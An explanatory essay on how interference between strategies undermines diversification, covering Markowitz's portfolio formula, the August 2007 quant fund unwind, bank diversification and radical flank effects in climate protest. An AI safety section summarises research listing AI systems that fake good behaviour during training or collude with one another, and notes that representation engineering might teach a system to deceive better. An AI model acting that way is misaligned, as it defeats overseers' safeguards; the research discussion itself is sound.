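# Why diversification can fail when strategies change one another's chances of success

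## How financial diversification works and what it assumes

Diversification means spreading money, effort or people over several bets. Investors do it with shares and bonds. Governments, campaigning movements and research funders do something similar when they back several routes to the same end. A *strategy portfolio* is a set of strategies that one or more actors pursue at the same time towards one goal. The usual argument for having one is that nobody knows in advance which strategy will work.

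That case borrows from finance, where holding one asset does not normally change what another returns. Pursuing one strategy, however, often changes another's chance of success. A disruptive protest can turn the public against moderate groups that want the same law. A missile shield can prompt a rival to build more missiles, which makes an arms treaty harder to reach. When one strategy lowers another's chance of success, the effect is called *interference*, and a portfolio with enough of it can do worse than its best strategy would have done alone.

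### Markowitz's formula

In *Portfolio Selection* (1952), the economist Harry Markowitz gave diversification its standard mathematical form. He began by rejecting the simplest rule an investor might follow, maximizing expected return (the average of the possible returns, each weighted by its probability). An investor who follows that rule puts everything into the security with the highest expected return, because a mixture can at best match it. Markowitz reasoned that a rule that never favours diversification must be inadequate, since diversification is both common and sensible.

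Expected return does not measure risk. Markowitz measured risk by variance, the average squared distance of a return from its expected value. The square root of variance is the standard deviation, which is in the same units as the return. On this view, an investor likes expected return and dislikes variance, and will often accept a lower expected return to reduce variance.

Take two assets. Let x₁ and x₂ be the fractions of the investor's money in each, adding up to 1. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be their expected returns, σ₁ and σ₂ their standard deviations, and ρ the correlation between them. *Correlation* is a tendency of two bets to succeed or fail together. The coefficient ρ runs from −1 (they always move in opposite directions) through 0 (no such tendency) to +1 (they move in lockstep). Then the portfolio's expected return E and variance V are:

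E = x₁μ₁ + x₂μ₂

V = x₁²σ₁² + x₂²σ₂² + 2x₁x₂ρσ₁σ₂

Diversification works because a portfolio's expected return is the weighted average of its assets' expected returns, while its variance can be lower than the weighted average of their variances. Suppose both assets have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and the investor puts half the money in each. The expected return stays at 8% whatever the correlation. If ρ is 0, the variance is 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.02, and the standard deviation falls to 14.1%. If ρ is 0.5, the last term of the formula adds 0.01 to the variance, and the standard deviation is 17.3%. The investor gains nothing only if ρ is 1, when the standard deviation stays at 20%.

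As a portfolio adds assets, the correlations between them come to determine most of its risk. In Markowitz's example, a portfolio of sixty railway securities is less well diversified than one of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. Sixty equal holdings, each with a standard deviation of 20% and a correlation of 0.5 with every other, have a combined standard deviation of 14.3%, slightly worse than the 14.1% of two uncorrelated ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the sixty holdings would have a combined standard deviation of 6.8%.

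### The assumption that matters

Diversification can reduce risk even when bets are not independent, although people often say it needs independence. In his paper, Markowitz rejected the idea that the law of large numbers would eliminate nearly all the risk in a large enough portfolio, because returns are "too intercorrelated". He included the covariance term in the formula because he expected this correlation. He also noted that mixing two portfolios of equal variance lowers the variance unless they are perfectly correlated, in which case the variance stays the same. Correlation can therefore reduce or eliminate the benefit of diversifying, but it cannot make diversifying harmful.

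The argument for diversification depends on the returns on offer staying the same whatever the investor buys. Markowitz stated this in a footnote to his discussion of the expected-return rule, where he said the results depend on anticipated returns being independent of the particular investor's portfolio. His treatment of variance makes the same assumption, because the investor chooses among portfolios for "fixed probability beliefs" about means and covariances. He also divided the problem into two stages, in which the investor first forms beliefs about how securities will perform and then uses those beliefs to choose a portfolio. That order makes sense only if the choice does not affect the beliefs.

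*Exogenous odds* are chances of success that do not depend on which other bets anyone makes. They can change over time. Markowitz acknowledged that the probabilities of different yields do, and promised a more general treatment that would allow for it. A probability that drifts with the economy is exogenous to an investor, as the weather is to a farmer.

The assumption that an investor's trades do not affect returns is close to true for a private saver. Buying a hundred shares in a railway does not change how many passengers it carries, and the purchase is too small to move the share price. The assumption is less safe for very large investors. In August 2007, for example, hedge funds' trades changed one another's returns.

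Diversification can produce a lower expected return than any of the assets would alone if holding one asset reduces the return on another. In the earlier example, two assets each have an expected return of 8%. If holding the second cut the first's expected return to 2%, an even split would have an expected return of 5%, worse than holding either asset alone. This could not happen with exogenous returns, because an average cannot be lower than its smallest value.

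### Independence, correlation and causal influence

Correlation is easily confused with influence, as two farms on the same river show. If each harvest depends only on local luck, such as a broken tractor or a blight in one field, the harvests are independent, and learning that one has failed tells an observer nothing about the other. If the main danger is drought, the farms will tend to fail in the same years, so their harvests are correlated. But neither farm affects the other, so leaving the upper farm unplanted would not save any of the lower farm's crop.

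If an upstream farm irrigates with water that a downstream farm needs, planting upstream reduces the harvest downstream. To detect this causal influence, one has to compare the downstream harvest with what it would be if the upstream farm were not there. The correlation coefficient does not measure that difference. An upstream farm that takes the same amount of water every year lowers the average downstream harvest without making the two harvests rise and fall together. Anyone who looked only at the yearly records might therefore find a correlation of zero and conclude that the farms were well diversified.

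Influence can also be helpful. For example, the upper farm might control pests for the whole valley. Interference is harmful influence, and someone looking for "uncorrelated bets" can miss it.

### Shared causes among AI alignment techniques

AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, illustrates correlation from a shared cause. Many researchers now favour "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection so that one can hold when another fails. Dung and Mai (2025) showed in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that the protection this gives depends heavily on whether the layers fail together. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion when the failures are independent, but one in ten when they occur in exactly the same circumstances.

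To find out which picture is nearer the truth, they compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. The conditions were:

- developers who are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety;
- extreme or sudden jumps in AI capability;
- AI systems that learn early in training to fake good behaviour;
- AI systems that collude with one another;
- narrow training that spills over into broad misbehaviour;
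- tasks where judging an answer is not much easier than producing one;
- training in good behaviour that generalizes dangerously to new situations.

Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already build language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A variant uses ratings from another AI system, guided by written principles. Weak-to-strong generalization trains a capable model under a less capable supervisor. Dung and Mai found that these three share almost all their weaknesses. Five of the seven conditions threaten all three, and collusion threatens all but human feedback, which doesn't use a second AI to rate answers. The weaknesses overlap because all three techniques adjust a model that has already acquired most of its abilities and rely on someone being able to tell good answers from bad.

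Other pairs share fewer weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a deceptive system but does little good if the debaters collude. Representation engineering finds and alters the internal patterns of activity associated with concepts such as honesty. It is vulnerable to early deception but not to collusion. In Dung and Mai's analysis, only dangerous generalization clearly threatens both techniques. They also considered two proposals that are more expensive. One, Scientist AI, is a design for a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. It avoids several of the common weaknesses, but it would probably be much less capable than its rivals, so companies would have a strong reason not to use it.

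A mediocre technique can be more useful than a good one if it shares fewer weaknesses with the techniques already in use. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding one that fails only 5% of the time, but always when the first fails too, reduces the chance of both failing together to 5%. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, reduces it to 2%.

These findings come from reasoning about how each technique works, with some support from published experiments, and Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. Two techniques might both be vulnerable to deception and still fail on different systems, so identifying a shared weakness does not measure how correlated their failures are. The comparison offers a plausible account of the common causes but little indication of how strong they are.

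Nearly all of it concerns shared causes of failure, like the drought in the farm example, rather than strategies that change one another's chances of success, like the irrigation. The one exception is Dung and Mai's worry that using representation engineering during training might teach a system to deceive more effectively instead of teaching it not to deceive. They count this as dangerous generalization. But if better deception then defeated other safeguards, the technique would also lower those safeguards' chances of success, and no amount of independence among the other strategies would make up for that harm.

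### When one success is enough

Investors add up the returns on all their investments, while people who pursue a portfolio of strategies often care about whether at least one succeeds. For example, a movement that wants a law passed needs only one route to work.

Suppose strategy A succeeds with probability 0.30 and strategy B with probability 0.10. If they are independent, both fail with probability 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63, so the chance of at least one success is 0.37, which is 0.07 higher than with A alone. The gain is less than 0.10 because B's success is redundant whenever A also succeeds.

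Correlation can remove that gain, but it cannot push the chance of at least one success below A's own 0.30. That chance equals 0.30 + 0.10 minus the chance that both succeed, which is at most 0.10 because both cannot succeed more often than B does. In the worst case, B succeeds only when A does, so adding B is useless but not harmful, and if B costs nothing there is no reason to leave it out.

Now suppose that pursuing B cuts A's chance of success from 0.30 to 0.15, perhaps because B angers the legislators whom A needs to persuade. B still has a 0.10 chance of success, and the outcomes are uncorrelated once both strategies are under way. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.235, which is lower than the 0.30 that A offers alone. Adding B therefore reduces the chance of success even though the outcomes are uncorrelated, and even if B is free.

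The break-even point follows from the same arithmetic. Write pA for A's chance when pursued alone, d for the drop that B causes in it, and pB for B's chance when both go ahead. Adding B helps if

1 − (1 − pA + d)(1 − pB) > pA

which rearranges to

pB > d / (1 − pA + d)

With pA = 0.30 and d = 0.15, adding B raises the overall chance of success only if B's own chance is more than 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.176. B's chance is 0.10. The probability that B succeeds and A fails is therefore 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085, which is less than the 0.15 by which B lowers A's chance. With a 10% chance of its own, B would help only if it lowered A's chance by less than about 0.078.

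The threshold rises quickly when A is strong:

| Drop that B causes in A's chance | Chance B needs if A alone has 0.30 | Chance B needs if A alone has 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.028 | 0.091 |
| 0.05 | 0.067 | 0.200 |
| 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| 0.15 | 0.176 | 0.429 |

When A is likely to succeed, there are few cases where A fails and B can succeed instead. A movement with poor prospects can therefore tolerate a good deal of interference from strategies that are unlikely to work, while one with a promising main strategy should be much more selective about what it adds. The formula also gives the right result in the extreme case where B eliminates A's chance of success, so that d equals pA. The threshold is then pA, because B has replaced A and must be more likely to succeed than A was.

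The rule assumes that the outcomes are independent once both strategies are running. More generally, the chance that B succeeds while A fails must exceed d. Positive correlation makes this condition harder to meet. If B succeeds only when A fails, B's chance of success just needs to exceed d.

### The portfolio argument in AI safety

AI safety writers have used the language of portfolios for years. *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Viktoriya Krakovna, 2017), a post published by the Future of Life Institute, argued for research groups that start from different assumptions, because nobody knew what advanced AI would look like. Some groups expected it to resemble the AI systems of the time, which favoured experiments on those systems, while others did not, which favoured theory. Groups also differed over whether to specify human values directly or have machines learn them from data,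 and over whether a system built from many separate parts would be easier to make safe.

On this view, a line of research belongs in the portfolio if it covers a reasonable assumption that others neglect. Krakovna defended the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's controversial work on these grounds, arguing that it rested on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. Krakovna also suggested that funders might screen proposals for quality and then choose at random among those that passed.

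This is the at-least-one argument, and it holds fairly well for research. The number of people studying each possibility has little effect on whether future AI systems will resemble present ones. Research groups may compete for staff and money, but a theorist's work does not usually make an experimenter's assumption false.

By June 2026 people had extended the argument from research to political strategies. An international treaty to pause AI development might be the best option in some futures and out of the question in others, for instance if the United States and China were at war. Tougher transparency rules for AI companies would be useful in many futures, while methods for verifying a pause would be vital in a few and irrelevant in the rest. They concluded that the field should prepare several plans, because so much was unknown and no single plan could be right for every future. As funding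 for AI safety grew, others used the argument to urge donors to look for uncorrelated bets instead of concentrating on the few projects with the highest estimated returns.

In AI policy, it is much harder to assume that the bets don't affect the odds. Strategies meant for different futures all have to be pursued at the same time, before anyone knows which future is coming. Officials who hear one group call for a treaty and another call for the state to take over AI development may respond to both at once. People who argue for political portfolios often know that governments and companies react to one another, and some say explicitly that interventions change the system they act on. But the advice to choose uncorrelated bets doesn't address that problem, because it protects against risks that the bets themselves don't affect, such as drought.

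### The objection about variance

Some people in AI safety think the comparison with finance is mistaken. Investors diversify to reduce variance and will accept a lower expected return in exchange, whereas AI safety work aims to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible. If that is the aim, effort should go wherever it reduces the probability of catastrophe most, and reducing variance has no value in itself.

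The arithmetic supports them, because an outcome that either happens or does not, with probability p, has variance p(1 − p). The variance depends only on p, so there is no separate risk to trade against the chance of success. In the example above, adding an independent B raised the chance of success from 0.30 to 0.37 and the variance from 0.21 to 0.233. Anyone trying to minimize variance would have rejected B and preferred a strategy that was certain to fail, since its variance is zero.

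So Markowitz's reason for diversifying does not apply here. Whether other reasons do depends largely on how quickly the benefit of extra effort diminishes. Imagine ten researchers and two independent strategies, either of which would have a 0.30 chance of success if all ten worked on it. If five people would have half that chance, an even split gives each strategy a 0.15 chance, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.278, slightly worse than if everyone worked on the same strategy. If returns diminish, so that five people can reach 0.20, the split gives 0.36, which is better. If a new field needs a critical mass, so that five people reach only 0.05, the split gives less than 0.10, and the team should all work on one strategy.

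It is not obvious which of these holds for AI safety. Working alone in a new area is hard, so returns may increase at first and diminish later. It is difficult to know when a small field has reached that turning point. If safety work helps only once it is fully mature, there is a case for putting everything into the approach that best fits the most likely kind of advanced AI. A researcher who is far better at one kind of work should probably do that work, regardless of what would balance the portfolio, because a field can be diverse even if each of its members specializes.

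Uncertainty about the future strengthens the case for spreading effort but is not enough on its own. Suppose the two strategies suit different futures, so that one can succeed only where the other cannot. The chance that either succeeds is then the sum of their separate chances. With diminishing returns, splitting the team gives 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40, better than the 0.36 for independent strategies. With strictly proportional returns, it gives 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30, the same as for an undivided team. Trying several approaches also shows which deserve more effort, and Dung and Mai point out that a technique can be worth keeping in reserve in case conditions change.

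These are good reasons to diversify even for someone who has no preference for low variance, but they assume that the strategies don't affect one another's odds. The calculation for the divided team treats each strategy's chance of success as depending only on the people assigned to it. If the five people on the second strategy cut the first strategy's chance from 0.20 to 0.10, the team's chance of success falls from 0.36 to 0.28, below the 0.30 it would have with all ten people on a single strategy.

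## August 2007: hedge funds whose trades changed one another's returns

In the first half of August 2007, several of the most consistently profitable hedge funds in the United States lost between 5% and 30% of their value. Hedge funds are private investment funds that can borrow heavily, and these used computer models to pick hundreds of shares at a time. Many were also market-neutral, which means they bought shares their models favoured and sold short an equal value of shares their models disfavoured, so that the effects of a general rise or fall in the market cancelled out. Selling short means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The funds were very well diversified by the usual standard, but they lost money together, at first on days when the stock market as a whole was rising.

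### A simulated fund

Hedge funds keep their holdings secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, studied the week indirectly. They took a simple trading rule from the 1990s and calculated what it would have earned each day. The rule buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. If Rᵢ is yesterday's return on share i and Rₘ is the average over all N shares, the position in share i is

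wᵢ = −(Rᵢ − Rₘ) / N

The rule makes money when yesterday's price movements partly reverse, as they often do. A share may have fallen only because somebody needed to sell it quickly, and whoever buys it then gets a discount. The rule loses money when prices keep moving in the same direction, as they do when someone sells off a large portfolio over several days. Its losses are therefore a useful sign of forced selling, whether or not any real fund traded this way.

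The middle column below shows the returns for a fund with $1 of purchases and $1 of short sales for every $1 of its own capital. The right-hand column shows the returns for a fund with $4 of each.

| Date | Return with little borrowing | Return with heavy borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
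| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |
| Whole week | −0.43% | −1.72% |

With little borrowing, the strategy's daily return had a standard deviation of 0.52% in 2006. The loss from Tuesday to Thursday was 7.6 times the standard deviation expected over three days. Yet a fund that did not cut its positions would have ended the week with an unremarkable loss. The funds that suffered most had cut their positions on Wednesday or Thursday and so missed much of Friday's recovery.

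Funds borrowed heavily because returns had been falling for years. Before trading costs, the strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline partly to competition, as investors put more money into the same opportunities, and partly to better technology and calmer markets. To match its 1998 return, a fund in 2007 would have needed total positions worth almost nine times its capital. So the funds had probably been lowering one another's returns gradually for a decade before they did so abruptly in August 2007.

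### How one fund's sale became another's loss

Khandani and Lo's explanation, which they call the unwind hypothesis, starts with the losses on American mortgages that were spreading through the credit markets that summer. A firm that owned both credit investments and a quantitative share portfolio probably needed cash or wanted to reduce its risk, and shares were the easiest thing to sell. It sold the shares it owned and bought back those it had sold short. These trades lowered the prices of the first group and raised those of the second, so any fund with similar positions lost on both.

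Many funds held similar positions. They had searched the same historical data for the same patterns, and many used the same commercial software to build their portfolios. As their losses grew, they reached limits set by their lenders or their own managers and had to sell too.

To see how the loop works, suppose that Fund A and Fund B own the same shares, and that every $1 billion of selling lowers the price by 1% (the *price-impact coefficient*). Fund B has $2 billion of capital and, with borrowed money, owns $10 billion of shares. Its lenders limit its holdings to five times its capital.

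1. Fund A has losses elsewhere and sells $2 billion of the shares. The price falls by 2%.
2. Fund B loses $0.2 billion, which leaves it with $1.8 billion of capital and a limit of $9 billion. Its shares are now worth $9.8 billion, so it sells $0.8 billion of them.
3. That sale lowers the price by another 0.8%. Fund B loses a further $0.072 billion and has to sell another $0.288 billion of shares.
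4. The rounds get smaller until the price has fallen by about 3.2% in total. Fund B has lost about 15% of its capital, compared with 10% from Fund A's sale alone.

Let λ be the price-impact coefficient, L the borrowing limit (5 in the example) and H the value of the shares held by all funds that are up against such a limit. Each price fall then causes another that is larger or smaller by a factor of

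m = λ(L − 1)H

Here m is 0.01 × 4 × 10 = 0.4, so the falls die out. With three funds like Fund B, m is 1.2. The second fall is 2.4%, larger than the first, and the third is about 2.6%. The falls start to shrink only once the funds have sold enough to bring H down, or once new buyers arrive. Fund B cannot calculate m because it doesn't know the other funds' holdings.

The evidence for the unwind hypothesis is circumstantial but fairly strong. Share indexes in the US and abroad rose on 7 and 8 August, so bad news about the economy does not explain the losses on those days. Friday's rebound suggests the earlier falls came from hurried selling, since prices would probably have stayed down if investors had learned bad news about the companies. Khandani and Lo ran the same simulation for August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was collapsing in a similar spiral in the bond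 markets, and found no sign of stress. They suggest fewer firms traded both bonds and shares in this way in 1998, and that share funds were smaller and borrowed less.

Khandani and Lo's second paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2008), used trade-by-trade records to move the start of the trouble back to July. It also considered the role of market makers, the traders who stand ready to buy when others want to sell. By 2007 many of them were hedge funds, with no duty to keep trading. A simulated market-making strategy did so badly that week that Khandani and Lo think many market makers withdrew, starting on 8 August. In the example above, their departure would raise λ, so each sale would do more damage.

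Khandani and Lo never saw any fund's positions, and in both papers they ask readers to treat the account sceptically. There is good evidence that many similar portfolios were being sold at once, but any explanation of who sold first, and why, is closer to guesswork.

### Risk from inside the market

Five years earlier, Danielsson and Shin (2002) had described this kind of event in general terms in *Endogenous Risk*. They distinguished exogenous risk, which comes from shocks outside a system, such as a storm, from endogenous risk, which comes from shocks that the participants create or amplify. Endogenous risk requires that people react to what is happening around them and that their reactions change what happens. Danielsson and Shin compared exogenous risk to roulette, where nobody's bet affects the wheel, and endogenous risk to poker. They thought that banks and regulators were managing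 risk as if it were exogenous.

Their main illustration was London's Millennium Bridge, which began to sway violently on its opening day in June 2000. Walkers push slightly sideways with each step. If a thousand people walk at random, those pushes should roughly cancel out, and the chance that everyone falls into step looks negligible. But when a gust moves the bridge, everyone adjusts their balance at the same moment, which moves the bridge further and makes them adjust again. In later tests, the sway grew slowly until 156 people were on the bridge, then increased sharply when ten more were added. The funds in the example cross a similar threshold when m passes 1.

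Danielsson and Shin argued that treating risk as exogenous does little harm when traders hold varied opinions and positions. In *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2010) later built a formal model in which traders act on the risk they perceive and their actions help create the actual risk.

### Safer banks that fail together

Variety between investors protects a market, but a diversified portfolio does not provide it. Two funds that own the same five hundred shares are both diversified, but they do not differ from each other. Wagner (2010) showed in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* that diversification can make each bank less likely to fail and a crisis across the whole system more likely.

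His model has two banks and two assets. The assets' returns are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value from 0 up to a maximum s. A bank fails if its portfolio returns less than a threshold d. At first each bank holds one asset, and then they diversify by swapping part of their holdings. Cadenas, Gzyl and Park (2020), in *How dark is the dark side of diversification?*, give formulas for the chances of failure. If d is a fifth of s, the formulas give these results:

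| Share of its asset that each bank swaps | A given bank fails | At least one bank fails | Both banks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 36% | 4% |
| A quarter | 10.7% | 16% | 5.3% |
| Half | 8% | 8% | 8% |

When the banks swap half, they own identical portfolios, so neither can fail without the other. With these numbers, swapping half is worse than swapping nothing only if a double failure costs more than eight times as much as a single one. If it costs between four and sixteen times as much, swapping a quarter is the best of the three options. It gives each bank most of the protection and adds little to the joint risk.

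Beale and colleagues (2011) studied the same conflict from the regulator's side in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. A regulator who cares most about avoiding several failures at once would want assets spread across banks differently than if each bank chose its own mix.

Cadenas and colleagues accept Wagner's mathematics but dispute the conclusion that regulators should discourage diversification. Banks and regulators commonly measure risk by *value at risk*, a loss that a portfolio should exceed only with some small, chosen probability. Cadenas and colleagues show that diversification can make both the individual banks and the system look safer by this measure. But they measure the system's risk by adding the two banks' positions together, as if the banks had merged. The total is the same whether one bank fails or both do, so their measure leaves out the harm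 that concerned Wagner.

Wagner's result is about correlation rather than interference, because an asset's return in the two-bank model does not depend on who holds it. It is relevant to August 2007 because similar holdings allow one fund's sale to hurt another. The result also matters to anyone who needs only one success, since the chance that at least one bank survives falls from 96% to 92% when both diversify fully. A movement in which every group pursues the same mixture of tactics has the same weakness, and may do better if its groups specialize.

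### Crowding and what to do about it

Investors call a strategy *crowded* when many of them hold the same positions. The factor m shows why crowding is dangerous and how funds might reduce the danger. They can borrow less, which lowers L. They can choose shares that trade in large volumes, which lowers λ, or shares that other indebted funds do not hold, which lowers H. A cap on the size of each fund would achieve little if new funds bought the same shares, because H measures the funds' combined holdings.

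Crowding is hard to observe directly, but trading records can show signs of it. At the end of each month, Khandani and Lo ranked about 1,400 companies on five measures that quantitative funds commonly use, such as the ratio of a company's book value to its market price. For each day from January to November 2007, they then calculated how much of the variation in trading between companies those rankings could explain. The share stayed below 5% before July and passed 10% in early August. Trading was also becoming more expensive. By 26 July, a trade of a given size moved prices about one and a half times as much as it had on 2 July. In principle, a fund could have noticed the crowding before the worst losses. But Khandani and Lo chose their measures after the event, when they knew what to look for, and Goldman Sachs's asset managers concluded in their own study that there had been no obvious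 early warning.

A stress test checks whether a bank or fund could survive a given shock. Danielsson and Shin argued that such tests should not assume that other investors do nothing, because their reactions may do more damage than the shock itself. In the example, a test of Fund B that allowed only for Fund A's sale would predict a loss of 10% instead of 15%. With three such funds, the test would leave out most of the loss.

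Safety rules can also reinforce the loop. British life insurers had to show that they could withstand a further 25% fall in the stock market, and an insurer close to failing that test had a reason to sell shares while prices were falling. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, British regulators suspended the test for several weeks, and they relaxed it in 2002 when markets fell again. Wagner's work suggests a more permanent remedy of making highly diversified banks hold more capital. Cadenas and colleagues note that regulators who relied on value at risk would do the opposite.

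### Why this interaction was easier to measure

Khandani and Lo had far better data than anyone who studies political strategies. Their second paper drew on about 805 million trades over 63 days, each with a time and a price. Because every gain and loss was in the same unit, they could compare a bad day with thousands of ordinary ones, and a crisis in shares with an earlier one in bonds. Prices also recovered within days, which helped to separate the effect of selling from the effect of news. A political campaign usually gets only one vote on its bill, and no exchange quotes hourly prices that would show how another group's protest changed the bill's chances.

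Even with all these data, the people closest to the events may not have understood them. In 2007 Khandani and Lo assumed that some of the traders involved already knew what had happened. A year later they doubted this, because each firm could see its own trades but perhaps not the wider pattern of trading.

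## Just Stop Oil and Last Generation: how radical protest affects moderate groups

To study how campaign groups affect one another, researchers can ask the public about one group before and after another stages a disruptive protest. Climate activism has given them many opportunities to do this. From 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil blocked roads, interrupted sports events and threw soup at a Van Gogh painting to demand that the government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. In Germany, Last Generation blocked traffic. Larger and more conventional groups, such as Friends of the Earth and Fridays for Future, were campaigning for climate action at the same time, and critics accused the disruptive groups of damaging the whole cause.

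The *radical flank effect* is the effect of a movement's radical groups on support for its moderate ones. It could be positive or negative. A group that lobbies and marches may look reasonable next to one that blocks motorways (*contrast*), or the public's dislike of the blockades may spread to everyone who shares the cause (*contamination*). Contamination is a form of interference. Contrast has the opposite effect, so it could make a radical group worth including in a strategy portfolio even if that group never won anything itself. For example, if a radical group with no chance of succeeding itself raises a moderate campaign's chance from 0.30 to 0.35, the portfolio's chance of success rises by 0.05.

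The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in his work on the US civil rights movement. He studied donations to seven major civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). Haines concluded that radical black groups had led white donors to give more to moderate organisations, according to *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, a summary of later polling by the research group Social Change Lab. Many people had believed instead that the radical groups caused a white backlash. Donations are good evidence of what donors wanted, but the timing is harder to interpret, because a group may turn to radical tactics in response to a moderate rival's growing support.

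### Experiments with invented activist groups

Experiments avoid that problem because the researchers decide who reads about radical tactics. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about the climate, with 2,772 participants. Everyone read about two groups in the same movement. One was a moderate group, described the same way to everyone. The other had either peaceful or radical tactics and either modest or sweeping goals. In the climate experiment, the radical tactics included damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones at employees' cars, and the sweeping goal was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year.

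When the other group used radical tactics, support for the moderate group was about 0.14 standard deviations higher in both experiments. This small effect would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile of support to about the 56th. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by 0.24 points but lowered support for the radical group by 0.95 points.

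The radical group's goals did not clearly affect support for the moderates. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders pay more attention to what activists do than to how they describe their aims. Participants' answers suggested that radical tactics increased support for the moderate group by making it seem less extreme in contrast and making people identify with it more. Participants' views on wider questions, such as climate policy, did not change.

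Two years earlier, Feinberg and Willer had found more worrying results with their colleague Kovacheff. *The activist's dilemma* (2020) reported six experiments on movements ranging from animal rights to opposition to abortion, with 3,399 participants in total according to the psychology site Psyciencia. Participants were less willing to support a movement when its activists blocked highways or vandalized property, and in five of the six experiments they also became less supportive of its central cause. This could hurt a moderate group even if it looks better than its radical neighbour, because the public would care less about the issue they share.

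Later experiments have produced conflicting evidence on whether radical protest reduces support for the cause. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a survey experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 people in France. Some read about a peaceful march, an occupied office building, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure, while a control group read about none of these. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. But in another survey experiment, Joly found that people disliked obstructive climate protests without significantly changing their views on the activists' goals. Nylund and colleagues also found no evidence of harm to the wider movement among 178 Australian students and 511 people in the UK, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox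 of radical climate protests* (2025). The French study had by far the largest sample, so its result deserves the most weight.

The French researchers also found no rise in support for a moderate climate group. If they divided their participants evenly, about 1,600 people read each of the five versions, enough to detect an effect of 0.14 standard deviations quite reliably. A small sample is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

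Sample size is a bigger problem in other studies. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) used fake newspaper articles to test the effects of violent tactics. In the British study (485 participants), two groups protested against a university's decision to serve less environmentally friendly food. Support for the peaceful group was 0.50 standard deviations higher when the other group was violent. In the American study (455 participants), the groups opposed fracking, and the peaceful group's gain was only 0.16 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance in a study of that size. But the violent group had 0.54 standard deviations less support when paired with a peaceful group than when both groups were violent. The contrast between the groups seems to have helped the moderates in the British study and hurt the radicals in the American one.

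Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans and found a gain for the moderates of 0.03. With so few participants, the margin of error is about 0.35 either way, so the result counts against an effect as large as 0.50 but is compatible with the 0.14 that Simpson and colleagues found. A two-group experiment would need about 1,600 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.14.

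What moderates say about radicals may matter more than the radicals' existence. *They're going too far* tested this on 1,407 Austrian adults who were not activists. A radical flank increased support for a moderate climate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions instead of endorsing them. Participants saw moderates who distanced themselves as less radical and identified with them more. If this holds outside an experiment, a moderate group can influence which of the two effects it gets, though distancing itself would somewhat strain its relations with the radicals.

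### The M25 blockade

In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists spent a week stopping traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto gantries above it. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey the same people just before and just after the protests. In total, 1,415 people answered both surveys. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues later published the findings in a scientific journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). Simpson also led the 2022 experiments, so the two results come from overlapping research teams.

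Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. That rise alone is weak evidence that the protests caused it, because the UN climate summit COP27 took place over the same fortnight and put the climate in the news every day. The researchers therefore compared changes in individual people's views, and found that those whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most also tended to show the largest increases in support for Friends of the Earth.

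Each extra point of awareness of Just Stop Oil went with only 0.09 extra points of support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which would account for about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point rise in support, or roughly a third, if awareness caused the support. But someone who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and the summit, and might have warmed to Friends of the Earth because of the summit. The researchers reply that such a person should also have become keener on climate policies, yet growing awareness of Just Stop Oil did not go with growing support for those policies. This is a reasonable answer, but news coverage may have affected opinions of organisations and policies differently.

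There were also signs of polarisation. Knowing more about Just Stop Oil tended to go with stronger support for climate policies among people who identified strongly with Friends of the Earth, but with weaker support among those who identified little with it. This pattern was clear in people's overall views but not in how their views changed over the fortnight, so the blockade may not have caused it.

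### Four meanings of "counterproductive"

Three years of Just Stop Oil protests give a longer record than one week on the M25. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, point out that critics who call the group counterproductive may mean any of four things. It might have harmed climate policy or the climate movement, and in each case it might have done so by changing public opinion or by changing what the government did. Their answers were:

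| | Harm to climate policy | Harm to the climate movement |
|---|---|---|
| Through public opinion | No | Unclear |
| Through government action | No | Possibly, through tougher protest laws |

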